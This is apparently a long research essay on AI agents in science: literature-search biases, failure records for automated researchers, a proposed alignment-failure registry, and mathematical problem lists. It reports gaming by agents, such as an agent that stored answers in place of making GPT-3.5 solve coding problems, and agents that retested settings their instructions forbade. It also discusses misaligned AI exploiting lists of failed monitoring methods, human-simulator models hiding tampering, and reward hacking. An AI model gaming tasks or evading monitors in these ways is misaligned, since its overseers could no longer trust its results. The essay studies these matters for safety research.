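An idea can also return without its source. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory and getting an elegant proof. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". A fresh query to a stronger version of the model found Alon's paper. Losing the source affects more than credit, because a reader who doesn't know where an idea came from can't look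 up its conditions or its known failures.

The Erdős searches had two advantages that most neglected ideas lack. Someone had kept each question on a list, and a mathematician could recognise the answer on sight.

### What AI literature search favours

When the request is more open-ended, models tend to pick papers that are already famous. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o suggested references for 10,000 papers from memory. About 90% of the suggestions that matched a real paper were among the 10% most cited in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the references the human authors chose.

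In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias when they removed citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models suggest replacements. The papers the models chose were cited up to 4.5 times as often as the originals. The difference was much smaller for citations that express disagreement, where two of the models chose slightly less cited papers than people had.

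Agents that search the web depend less on memory, but they still miss a lot. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent found 21% of the papers that experts had cited in surveys, and newer agents found at most 25%. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested agents on pre-2005 studies of a heart protein, and the best agent missed about half of the 19 papers on an expert list. These agents are still far better than what most researchers used before. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reports that a system that reads a whole paper and follows chains of references finds roughly ten times as much of the relevant literature as a keyword search.

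The evidence is mixed on whether AI models favour newer work. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added made-up dates to passages, and all seven models they tested favoured the passages with newer dates. But Liu and colleagues' models, working from memory, cited older papers than people did, especially to express disagreement. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) found that systems which select papers by similarity of content retrieve newer and less-cited papers than people choose. That could help a recent paper that nobody noticed. It would help a book chapter from the 1970s less, because AI reviews tend to leave out books and older work that isn't freely available online, as *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) warns.

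AI seems less dependent on personal contact. In Liu and colleagues' data, people cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7% to 10% of the time, and the models did so less than 2% of the time. A model would not have needed a colleague down the corridor to connect Polchinski's work to Romans's. Models can also make connections between fields, which Ke and colleagues found to be the source of most of the strongest revivals. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes a model that got past an obstacle in computational geometry by retrieving a theorem from a distant branch of mathematics.

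Whether agents pick up a neglected idea may depend a lot on whether they can see what other agents have chosen to read. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, showed 1,000 agents the abstracts of 114 economics papers and asked which they would read in full. Agents that chose independently picked 90 different papers between them, while those that saw earlier agents' choices picked 73. In a second experiment, Chupilkin credited randomly chosen papers with five selections that no agent had made. Later agents selected those papers 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the rest. A few early readers could therefore attract many more to a neglected paper, regardless of its quality.

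## Do records of failure help automated researchers or confine them?

Better literature search also turns up more accounts of failed work. In 2026, several groups tested what AI agents do with them. The records mostly helped agents start faster, but in the most detailed test they also seemed to keep a stronger model from developing better ideas of its own. In other studies, agents ignored written warnings or drew the wrong lesson from their own failures.

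### Keeping the dead ends

Papers seldom report failures, so *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing papers with an "Agent-Native Research Artifact", a folder of files written for AI agents. The folder has separate parts for the reasoning, the code, the raw results and an exploration tree, which shows how the project branched into questions, decisions, experiments, changes of direction and dead ends. The entry for each dead end gives the hypothesis, how it failed and what the researchers learned.

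Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 runs by 21 models on 228 tasks to estimate how much agents spend on failure. Runs that fell short of a task's reference score accounted for 90.2% of the dollar cost and 59.2% of the tokens. Failure records could save only part of this, because a failure has to happen once before it can be recorded. The clearest duplication was in runs that rederived solutions other agents had already found. These runs used 14.4% of all tokens.

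The researchers then tested whether agents could find information in the folder about past failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 35 questions about what earlier runs had tried and why it hadn't worked. Its accuracy was 81.4% with the folder and 15.7% with a conventional write-up and code. A gap was almost guaranteed, since the write-up left out nearly all the failures. The result shows that agents can retrieve such information, which they must do before they can use it in research.

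### The same record, two models

Liu and colleagues tested its use in research on five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems that a program scores. On each task, two agents started from the same official solution and had eight hours and up to $50 to improve it. One agent had a write-up in the style of a paper, while the other had the full folder, including dead ends from earlier agents' runs. The researchers removed every earlier attempt that beat the official solution, so that neither agent could copy a better answer.

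With Sonnet 4.6, the agent with the folder made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks and finished ahead on three. Its head start was largest on a task that involved writing a program to get GPT-3.5, a much older model, to solve 165 coding problems. One earlier agent had bypassed GPT-3.5 on problems it recognised and supplied stored answers instead. That attempt scored below the official solution, but the folder listed it as a promising direction and further work on prompts as a dead end. The agent with the folder was planning a library of answers within ten minutes and had solved 78 problems after four and a half hours. The other agent spent more than six hours, mostly on prompts, before it found the same method, and it solved 68.

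This success involved storing answers, which defeats the apparent purpose of a task about getting GPT-3.5 to write them. Records of earlier attempts can pass on such tricks along with sound advice.

Another task was to repair a language model whose 50,257 word vectors the testers had shuffled. The agent without the folder tried to work out the original order, failed, and wrote a new version of its method five and a half hours later. The agent with the folder, which listed related methods as dead ends, never tried this method. The third task was to train a small chatbot, and the folder described a bug in the official method and how to fix it. The agent with the folder still ran into the bug but finished ahead of the agent without it.

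The agent with the folder lost the other two tasks. One was to make a calculation run faster on a GPU. The agent with the folder used its designs to get a good score after 11 minutes, while the other agent needed 37 minutes to get any score. But the other agent then realised that every input number would fit into 8 bits. Compressing the numbers helped cut memory traffic from about 2 gigabytes to 0.5, and that agent took the lead after about 75 minutes. The agent with the folder also thought of using 8-bit numbers but never tried it, and stayed with the design the folder recommended.

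The other lost task was to train a language model without several standard operations. The agent without the folder settled on one design and refined it for the full eight hours. The agent with the folder built and trained the alternatives listed there, one after another, and none beat the simpler design.

Liu and colleagues also ran these two tasks with an older model, Sonnet 4.5, and the results reversed. Lower scores are better:

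| Task | Model | With the folder | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU calculation | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| GPU calculation | Sonnet 4.6 | Finished behind | Finished ahead |
| Restricted language model | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| Restricted language model | Sonnet 4.6 | 1.02 | 0.69 |

On the language-model task, the older model did better with the folder, nearly matching the newer model without it. The newer model did worse with the folder, about as badly as the older model without it. Both agents with the folder had the same list of alternatives, but the older model kept them as backups and spent about seven hours on one design, whereas the newer one managed to build them all.

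Liu and colleagues suggest that a record is more useful when it contains what the agent couldn't have discovered alone. They propose labelling each entry with the class of model that failed, so that later agents can discount old failures. The same reasoning applies to attempts that people abandoned.

The evidence for this trade-off is thin. Each score in the table comes from a single run, so luck could explain the reversal. The folder contained advice and partial successes as well as dead ends, so the test can't isolate the effect of recording failures. Removing the attempts that beat the official solution may have made earlier agents look less successful than they were. On the GPU task, the newer model took the best remaining score as a guide to what was possible, so this filtering may have caused some of the confinement.

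### A duty to respond

An agent can ignore a folder of old failures. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tries to prevent this by requiring agents to respond to each record. After a failed attempt, a separate "curator" agent reads the code and output and writes a short record. It describes what the first agent tried, what happened, why it failed and what to try instead. The curator also has to classify the failure using fixed options:

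| Field | Options |
|---|---|
| Layer | The code, communication or the method failed; in the physics tests, also the hypothesis or the measurement |
| Scope | The failure is local, limited to certain conditions, or general |
| Degree | The result was, for example, contradicted, inconclusive or unstable |
| Action | Retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route |
| Risk | Ranges from a minor omission to false progress |

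Before its next experiment, the research agent has to mark each record as adopted or rejected and give a reason. A separate curator is meant to stop the agent that failed from describing its own attempt as a near miss.

Wang first tested the records on 38 data-analysis tasks with Sonnet 4.6:

| What the agent received | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, first attempt | 12 (31.6%) |
| Nothing, fresh attempt | 12 (31.6%) |
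| One record of one failed attempt | 14 (36.8%) |
| Code and error messages from earlier attempts, over three rounds | 17 (44.7%) |
| One record distilled from three failed attempts | 18 (47.4%) |

Agents therefore solved two more tasks with a single record than with a plain retry, and one more with the distilled record than with the raw error messages. The second comparison was uneven, because agents with the distilled record had four attempts and those with raw messages had three. The distilled record was shorter than the raw messages, but the whole process used about 101,000 tokens on a typical task, against 56,000.

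A good diagnosis helped in one of these tasks, where the agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. The agent trained a neural network with three different sizes and settings, and ran out of time on all three attempts. The curator recognised that they had all failed because training such a network on an ordinary processor took too long. It recommended linear regression, and the next attempt passed. The raw error messages had contained the same evidence, but the agent had responded to them by adjusting the network.

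Wang also tested whether records help with new problems, using equations that describe how a current interacts with waves. Agents first built up 58 records, 43 of failures and 15 of successes, from work on these equations and simpler ones. Other agents, running Sonnet 4.5, then attempted three new tasks. They solved none without records, one with only the success records, and all three with either the failure records alone or both kinds. Wang explains that methods that worked on a simpler equation often failed on the combined equations, and the failure records showed where.

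Three tasks are too few to establish this. The "failure" label is also misleading, because some of these records included settings that had worked. In a task about a wave meeting a sudden step in the current, one such record gave a strength of artificial smoothing that had already worked on that kind of step, and the agent used it and passed. The test therefore supports keeping detailed records of failure, but it doesn't show that agents learn more from failures than from successes.

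Records can also mislead agents outside the conditions they came from. On four tasks with a different set of wave equations, agents solved none without records, two with the old records, and three with records made for the new equations. On one task, an agent followed the old records and chose a method that suited the first equations but was unstable on the new ones. Agents without records failed that task too, so the bad advice didn't turn a success into a failure, but it could have on an easier task.

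### Warnings that agents ignored or got wrong

Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe twelve weeks in which agents ran more than 220 experiments on Amazon's book recommendations. The instructions for one system stated that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting and should not be tested again. Agents still tested it at least six times, often reasoning that the circumstances were different this time.

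Chandran and colleagues blame limited memory and a tendency to rationalise. Wang's requirement that an agent give a reason for rejecting a record would make rationalisations easier to spot, but the agent could still give the same excuse. Sometimes the excuse is correct, since a much larger dataset might make 100 epochs reasonable. A better warning would specify what has to change before another test is worthwhile.

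Agents can also misunderstand why they failed. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which the player frees boards by moving screws into empty holes. A player who fills the last hole without freeing a board is stuck, but the game doesn't indicate this. The researchers restarted 24 failed attempts, giving the agent either no memory of the failure, the full history, or a summary written by an agent. In 79% of the retries, the agent reached exactly the same dead end. Agents with the full history did so at least as often as agents with no memory.

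All 24 summaries attributed the failure to things like missed clicks or missing observations. None included the fact that the holes had run out, and 15 contained instructions for the next agent to resume the failed plan. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a record helps only if it contains a causal lesson that changes the next plan. That is plausible, but they didn't test a summary with the right cause. In a separate experiment, telling agents, correctly, that the board needed recovery raised the number that escaped from 8 of 24 to 23 of 24. Most of the agents that recovered with such help then built another dead end. Giving agents the rules of all the games raised the share of rules they could state correctly from 43% to 88%, but raised the share of levels they completed only from 50% to 60%. A correct explanation may therefore be necessary but not enough.

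In open-ended research, agents may also declare a dead end too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests. One had to find a way to detect when a model is receiving data unlike what it was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no internal signal would help, which one of the original researchers called "a huge leap". If that conclusion were recorded as a dead end, a later agent might avoid a direction that nobody had properly tested.

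Even an accurate record of failure can make an agent too cautious. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that became conservative after its first bold idea failed and would not have recovered without outside prompting. At Amazon, a second agent prompted the research agent whenever progress stalled. After the research agent had tried several new ways of combining the same features, the second agent told it that the problem was the input representation. Within three more experiments, the share of test cases in which six recommendations included the customer's next purchase rose from 5.48% to 5.98%.

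### Cause, scope and remedy

The strongest evidence for failure records comes from the narrowest kind, a list of software bugs. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) gave two agent systems a shared list that paired code that had crashed with a working replacement, if an agent had found one. They ran each system ten times on each of nine data-prediction competitions, both with and without the list. With the list, the number of runs that scored well enough to place in the top 10% of human entrants rose from 22 to 38 out of 90 for one system and from 18 to 29 for the other. In the first system, repeat encounters with known bugs fell from 46% to 7.8%.

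Au and colleagues also added rules that stopped hopeless attempts, so the list may not explain all of the improvement, and they tested only one small model, GPT-5-mini. Still, such a list should help, because the cause of a crash is usually clear, the failure applies to a particular software version, and an agent can quickly check the replacement. The list also leaves the agent free to choose its research approach.

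A useful record of a failed research idea needs the same three things: the cause, the conditions under which the idea failed, and something else to try. But the suggested alternative can also confine an agent. On the GPU task, the recommended design was good enough to keep the stronger agent from pursuing a better one. Giving the record to only some of the agents in a team could help prevent this, since the others could look for ideas it doesn't contain. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest hiding parts of the record from more capable agents.

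None of these tests concerned alignment. The closest evidence is Chen and colleagues' inconclusive test of a shared forum. None measured whether a record could help agents change how they framed a problem, either. In nearly all of them, agents worked towards a fixed target and could see when they had missed it. The failures that matter most in alignment may not be visible in this way. A human simulator, for example, reports what a human would believe rather than what the model knows, so a curator would see no failure to record.

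## What would a machine-readable registry of alignment research need?

The agents in those tests read records that someone had prepared for them. Alignment research has no comparable record of its failures. It has lists of projects, collections of papers, a new journal and a proposal for a database, but none reliably records why work stopped. A registry would be a public database with one entry per attempt, in a fixed format that people and programs can search.

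### What exists now

The broadest list is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 agendas. A typical entry gives the theory of change, some of the researchers, the funders, an estimate of full-time staff, published critiques and recent outputs. The data is also available as a spreadsheet, so programs can already read it. But the review covers only public work up to 30 November 2025. Its compilers are not specialists in most of these areas and spent about two hours on each entry.

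Arb Research also tries to track "things which didn't pan out", but it does so by listing the names of inactive projects under the heading "Graveyard", with almost no explanation. The Graveyard in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* included MIRI's agent foundations team. The 2025 Graveyard has only two entries and omits MIRI's team, so a closure recorded one year can be missing from the next year's list.

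Other projects collect the writing itself. StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* holds tens of thousands of documents and grew out of a 2022 collection described in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*. In August 2024, the dataset's latest upload was nine months old. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a set of entries, each condensed from a paper by an AI model and short enough that another AI can scan them all and pick which papers to read. Neither project can include failures that nobody wrote up.

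The Alignment Journal began inviting submissions in 2026 and planned to open to everyone in October. Its editors want more negative results, including impossibility theorems, counterexamples and attempts at formalisation "that failed for an articulable reason". But a paper's main claim has to matter beyond any particular model or dataset, and the editors turn away most benchmark papers and training methods judged mainly by performance, so few failed training runs would qualify. MIRI's abandoned project might not qualify either, because its leaders couldn't say why it had failed.

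Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* comes closest to describing a registry. Researchers would submit their plans before running an experiment, and a linked journal would guarantee to publish whatever they found. Scher thought automated researchers might combine thousands of small studies, which no person could do. But he concluded that the idea was probably not worthwhile, partly because it would need so many researchers to take part. He suggested small grants for writing up negative results instead.

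### Designs to borrow

Nanopublications, which Groth, Gibson and Velterop described in 2010, are single scientific statements in a form that computers can read. Each contains the statement, where it came from, and who published it and when. Someone can correct or dispute one claim separately from the rest of the paper. The format suits simple claims, such as that a drug binds to a protein, better than it suits a team's reasons for losing hope in an approach.

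The Open Research Knowledge Graph, run by Germany's national library of science and technology, describes each paper by its research problem, methods and results. Readers can then generate a table comparing papers on the same problem. The comparison works only if contributors use the same terms for similar things.

Clinical trial registries, unlike either of these, contain entries that researchers create before they know the result, so anyone can see when a result is missing. Leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005, and a 2007 US law required many trials to report results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion.

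Compliance with the law has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The law allowed heavy fines, but regulators had not yet imposed any.

Registration still seems to have changed what gets published. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration began, 57% found a significant benefit, compared with 8% of the 25 published later. Other things also changed over that period, including the standard of ordinary care. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that 96% of ordinary psychology papers had positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results are known. Part of this gap may be because researchers choose that format for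 riskier hypotheses.

No law would require teams to report to an alignment registry, so it would probably get fewer reports than a legally required one unless funders insisted. A funder could, for example, hold back the last part of a grant until the team had updated its entry.

### A sample entry

The entry below describes an invented experiment on the diamond-in-the-vault problem. In it, a team hoped to stop a model from becoming a human simulator by showing it each scene through two cameras.

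| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Abandoned; not proved impossible |
| Claim tested | Penalising a model when its answers from the two cameras disagree makes it report tampering that neither camera shows |
| Conditions | Model with 8 billion parameters; 6,000 simulated training scenes, with conflicting footage in 180 |
| Evidence | One training run. The model reported 124 of 400 hidden tamperings (31%), against 116 (29%) without the penalty. Code and outputs attached |
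| Cause of failure | Suspected: the model learned a wrong answer that fits both views. Not ruled out: too few scenes with conflicting footage |
| Confidence | 85% that this set-up gives no gain above 10 points; 30% that the general idea cannot work |
| What would reopen it | A training set with conflicting footage in at least a third of the scenes |
| Last review | 12 November 2026, by a researcher outside the team |

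The status field keeps readers from mistaking an abandoned attempt for an impossibility result, and a narrow claim keeps them from overgeneralising. If the entry recorded only that "consistency training failed", agents might not try the similar method that worked best against deception in the study by Chen and colleagues.

The recorded conditions let an agent check whether its own plan differs from the failed one. The evidence field separates what the team saw from what it concluded. Here the difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of about 3, so the result makes a large gain unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

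Listing more than one possible cause keeps readers from being too sure of the remedy. More data might be all the model needs if it saw too few conflicts, but more data of the same kind won't help if it learned a wrong answer that fits both views. The two confidence figures keep readers from applying the team's certainty about one experiment to the whole idea.

The reopening condition is meant to keep a direction from staying closed after the obstacle has gone. When someone releases a new dataset or a stronger model, a program could search for every entry whose condition the release meets. A list of papers can't be searched this way, which may be the best reason to build a registry. Readers can tell from an old review date that nobody has compared the entry with recent work.

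*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a similar format for null results in all sciences, with fields such as hypothesis, protocol, outcome and effect size. This format suits completed experiments better than abandoned ones, which may have no clear result to enter.

### Getting failures written down

Most failures are never submitted to a journal. Lee cites a 2014 study in which Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results from a set of social-science experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. Even a journal that welcomes negative results can't publish those that nobody writes up. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists the usual reasons for not writing them up, which also apply in AI: journals often reject papers on negative results, writing them takes time from other work, and few people cite them.

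When failures are missing, the published record is misleading. Lee describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of these articles, 93% reported beating standard methods, but 79% of those claims came from comparisons with a weak version of the standard method. An agent that learned the field from these articles would be far too optimistic about how well machine learning solves these equations.

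Recording research automatically could solve part of the problem. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that AI scientists can write up negative results quickly and cheaply. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026) describes software that saves each hypothesis, experiment and result as a separate record while agents work, including runs that failed, timed out or were cancelled. For human projects, an agent could draft an entry from the team's code history and notes, and the team could correct it.

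But a log of what happened doesn't show why people gave up, and software can't capture an idea that a researcher rejected on a walk. Luo tested whether the system detects damaged or altered records, not whether anyone does better research with them. Someone still has to supply the suspected cause and the reopening condition, perhaps in a half-hour interview when a project ends. An interview is much less work than writing a paper, and a funder could pay for it.

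### Keeping entries current and accurate

At two hours each, 70 agendas take about 140 hours a year to review. A registry of 10,000 failed attempts would take 5,000 hours even at half an hour each, the work of about three full-time people. Arb Research already expects its list to become too long to compile by hand, and is considering continuous updates. Maintainers could reduce the work by reviewing an entry only when someone meets its reopening condition or plans to rely on it. They could also adopt the rule Luo's software uses for corrections, where each one becomes a new record linked to the old one, so readers can see what people used to believe and when they changed their minds.

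A recent entry can still be wrong about why an attempt failed. Lee separates failures caused by a flawed method, failures in which a sound experiment found no effect, and failures that nobody can assign to either group. Many abandoned attempts probably belong in the last group. An entry may also record a good idea as a failure because an agent made a mistake. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) classifies the mistakes agents make when they try to rediscover published findings. Some agents test only a handful of samples, some write the code but never run it, and some run the right experiment but misread the data.

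Scher wanted a minimum standard of competence, because a failure is almost no evidence about the technique if the experiment was badly run. But the people qualified to apply this standard may have better uses for their time. Attaching the code and raw outputs at least lets later researchers add a different explanation of the failure without repeating the experiment.

### Categories that fix a framing

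A central list could narrow the field through its headings alone. In 2025 Shallow Review's *Methodology* replaced the previous year's main division, between "control" and "understanding", with one between "black-box" work, which deals with a model from the outside, and "white-box" work, which looks at its internals. The same project can therefore be grouped with different work from one year to the next, and an agent told to fill gaps in the list would find different gaps. The compilers also matched many agendas to a fixed set of "orthodox" alignment problems, so an agenda aimed at a problem outside that set would appear to address no problem at all.

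The compilers sensibly describe their categories as specific to one year, but an agent could easily miss that caveat. A registry could store the entries separately from the categories and let rival groups publish their own categories. Someone who frames the danger as hidden knowledge could then tag the same experiments differently from someone who frames it as lying. Searching by meaning rather than by heading would also help, although the compilers got poor results when they used software to group the papers.

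Scher saw that a shared list could lead researchers to anchor on what others were doing, or could help them avoid all trying the same bad idea first.

### Misuse and training data

A list of monitoring methods that failed could show an attacker, or a misaligned AI system, which methods still don't work. Detailed records of failures may also help people build more powerful AI, which was part of MIRI's case for secrecy. Some people in the field would keep nearly all AI research private, because far more people are trying to build powerful systems than to align them. Scher noticed that if only the dangerous entries are withheld, a conspicuous gap in the registry might show a newcomer where to look.

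Entries could also do harm if they end up in training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that writing about AI can be self-fulfilling, because models trained on stories of misaligned AI become more misaligned. The evidence comes from written scenarios in which a model chooses between two actions, so it is a weaker guide to how an agent would behave in real work. But a large registry of deceptive models is the sort of text that could have this effect.

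The registry could include a unique string of characters in each entry so that developers can filter the text out of training data. Agents would then have to find the entries through search or receive them in a prompt, so the entries would reach fewer agents than they would through training. For dangerous entries, the registry could publish the status and a general description, and release the details only to vetted researchers. These measures would reduce the damage but not prevent it, since vetted researchers can leak the details and developers can ignore the string.

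### Unreliable entries from agents

Automatic capture makes a registry more likely to fill with poor entries. Lee, who wants more failures published, warns that publishing large numbers of them without filtering could be worse than the current lack of reporting.

Even careful compilers miss errors. Arb Research used language models only for simple tasks and reviewed the results closely. Yet a commenter from AE Studio reported that all three titles listed for the company's work were invented, although the links led to real papers. The entry also cited a critique that didn't seem to exist.

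*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sets a higher standard. It covers 487 public disclosures of security problems with AI agents, and each record includes a source, a supporting quotation and a list of what remains unknown. A second person checked every record, which is feasible for hundreds of entries but not for every failed run by thousands of agents. The Alignment Journal considers about $3,000 per paper a reasonable amount to spend on reviewers, but that would be far too much for a single failed run.

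Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every entry. If 5% of one agent system's entries are wrong, a checker who reruns 60 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad entry. The registry could then mark everything from that system as unreliable until someone had examined it. Until a system had passed such a check, its entries could stay in a separate section that other agents don't search by default.

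## Do lists of open problems change what gets worked on?

A list of open problems is supposed to attract researchers to questions nobody has answered. The best evidence on whether such lists change what people and AI agents work on comes from mathematics, where mathematicians have published them for more than a century and AI systems have been working through some of them since 2025.

### Hilbert's list and the Clay prizes

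On 8 August 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert gave a talk at a congress in Paris about the future problems of mathematics. He described ten and soon published a full list of 23. Even a partial solution to one of them has brought mathematicians great prestige, according to *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* (Grattan-Guinness, 2000). But the list made little impression at the time. Only two people commented after the talk, and one of them said his own colleagues had essentially solved the second problem already. Hilbert didn't mention the talk when he described the congress to a friend two weeks later. Henri Poincaré, his great rival, never explicitly worked on any of the problems.

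Hilbert's selection was personal and hurried. Fermat's last theorem and the three-body problem, two of the most spectacular problems of the day, appeared in his introduction but not in his list. The only entry on applied mathematics was a vague call for axioms for physics. The list also omitted what became functional analysis, a subject closely tied to the work that occupied Hilbert from 1903 to 1910. Grattan-Guinness thinks the list's later glamour may have distorted the field's priorities somewhat. If so, the list did change what people worked on, though not always for the better.

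A list's effect is hard to separate from the fame its problems already had. The Riemann hypothesis, part of Hilbert's eighth problem, had been open since 1859. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put it on another list, of seven problems, and offered $1 million for solving each. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes them as classical questions that had resisted every attempt for many years. Mathematicians would have worked on them anyway. Grigori Perelman, the first person to solve one of the seven, turned down the money.

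No study seems to have measured what a problem list does to a field, but one has measured the effect of prizes for past work. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) compared prizewinning topics with similar topics that had won nothing, drawing on more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. In the five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics produced 40% more papers and attracted 37% more newcomers than the others. Funding did not explain the difference. The result makes it plausible that public recognition draws researchers to a topic, but prize committees may also be good at spotting topics that are about to grow.

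*The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics* (2020) reports that fields organised around a few famous conjectures tend to have higher status. One of its measures is how often the word "conjecture" appears in reviews of a field's papers. Fields medals also tend to go to people who have made progress on a well-known problem, so an ambitious newcomer has a reason to choose a listed one. But the causation could run the other way, if prestigious fields attract the people who pose memorable conjectures.

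### Erdős's problems

Thomas Bloom's website of Paul Erdős's problems is a better test, because many of its entries were obscure. Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI has since solved had been forgotten by mathematicians "until the website popularised them". The list can't merely have recorded existing interest in those problems.

People were the first to respond to the list. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, some because someone had found or checked an old proof. When Bloom added a comment section, strangers began to work together. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company, posted an argument about a problem from 1981 and defended it against a critic who turned out to be Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians.

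The pace then rose. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* counted 420 problems that were no longer open at the end of October 2025, and by early August 2026 the number was 565. That is about 16 more a month, up from between five and six. But Bloom also added 112 problems in those nine months, and some may already have been solved when they were added, so the real increase could be much smaller.

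AI companies took an interest because the site had gathered scattered problems into a collection they could use as a benchmark. But hobbyists and undergraduates using public models got most of the early results, which surprised Bloom. Two of them, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, noticed that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they told it a problem was unsolved. They did better by presenting the problem as easier than it was. An agent that reads "open" on a list may therefore try less hard.

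The list also drove some people away. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve them because AI now can. Bloom complains about AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

### Which problems the agents chose

Agents need more than a one-sentence description of a problem on a web page. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, an open-source library that states unsolved problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In May 2026, a DeepMind team ran an agent on all 353 statements about Erdős problems then in the library. It resolved nine, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled.

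They also point out that the agent attempted whichever problems the community happened to have written in Lean, and that nobody had selected them for their mathematical interest. So a volunteer who translated a minor conjecture into Lean had more influence on that run than a mathematician who had explained in English why a major one mattered.

Adamczewski and Bloom tried to correct this. In August 2026 Bloom chose 65 open problems that he considered among the most interesting and difficult, and the pair published them as 68 Lean statements, 18 of which they had to write themselves. The selection still reflects one person's taste, much as Hilbert's did. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of Erdős and Bloom.

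This list is recent enough that we can trace its uptake. Five models each attempted every statement once, with a budget of $300 per attempt. A then-unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the others resolved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, it resolved five, including a question about sets of whole numbers that dated from 1931. Then in October, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), these solved many of the problems on the list.

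The uptake was fast, but Bloom's selection may not have caused it. At least 90% of the 700 proofs must have been for problems outside his selection, so OpenAI was evidently working on open problems in bulk. The translation into Lean may have mattered more than the selection. Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counted 576 resolved Erdős problems in mid-October, and 313 of them had a solution in Lean.

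### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, and it gives the best possible estimate of the number of primes up to a given size. It is the only problem on both Hilbert's list and Clay's.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. This was possible because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts had checked its wording. Volunteers put this official statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved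 exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, some by outside programmers, then confirmed the proof itself. If nobody had written the statement down in advance, the volunteers would first have had to agree on how to state the hypothesis in Lean.

Alpöge had dreamed of solving it since childhood, so neither list explains why he worked on it. But listed problems attract computing power as well as people. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is also one of Clay's seven.

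The Clay Mathematics Institute expects the path from the announcement to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It set its prizes partly to encourage new ideas useful far beyond the problems themselves, and people can't extract those ideas from a proof until they understand it. So even when a problem is stated precisely, a correct answer may be only part of what the people who listed it wanted.

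### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The best-known problem list in AI safety is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016. They wanted to turn vague worries about accidents into research that people in machine learning could start on straight away, and they illustrated each of five problems with a cleaning robot:

| Problem | What the robot might do |
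|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest route |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that its camera can't see it |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone because nobody has time to check every item |
| Safe exploration | Learn about mopping by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

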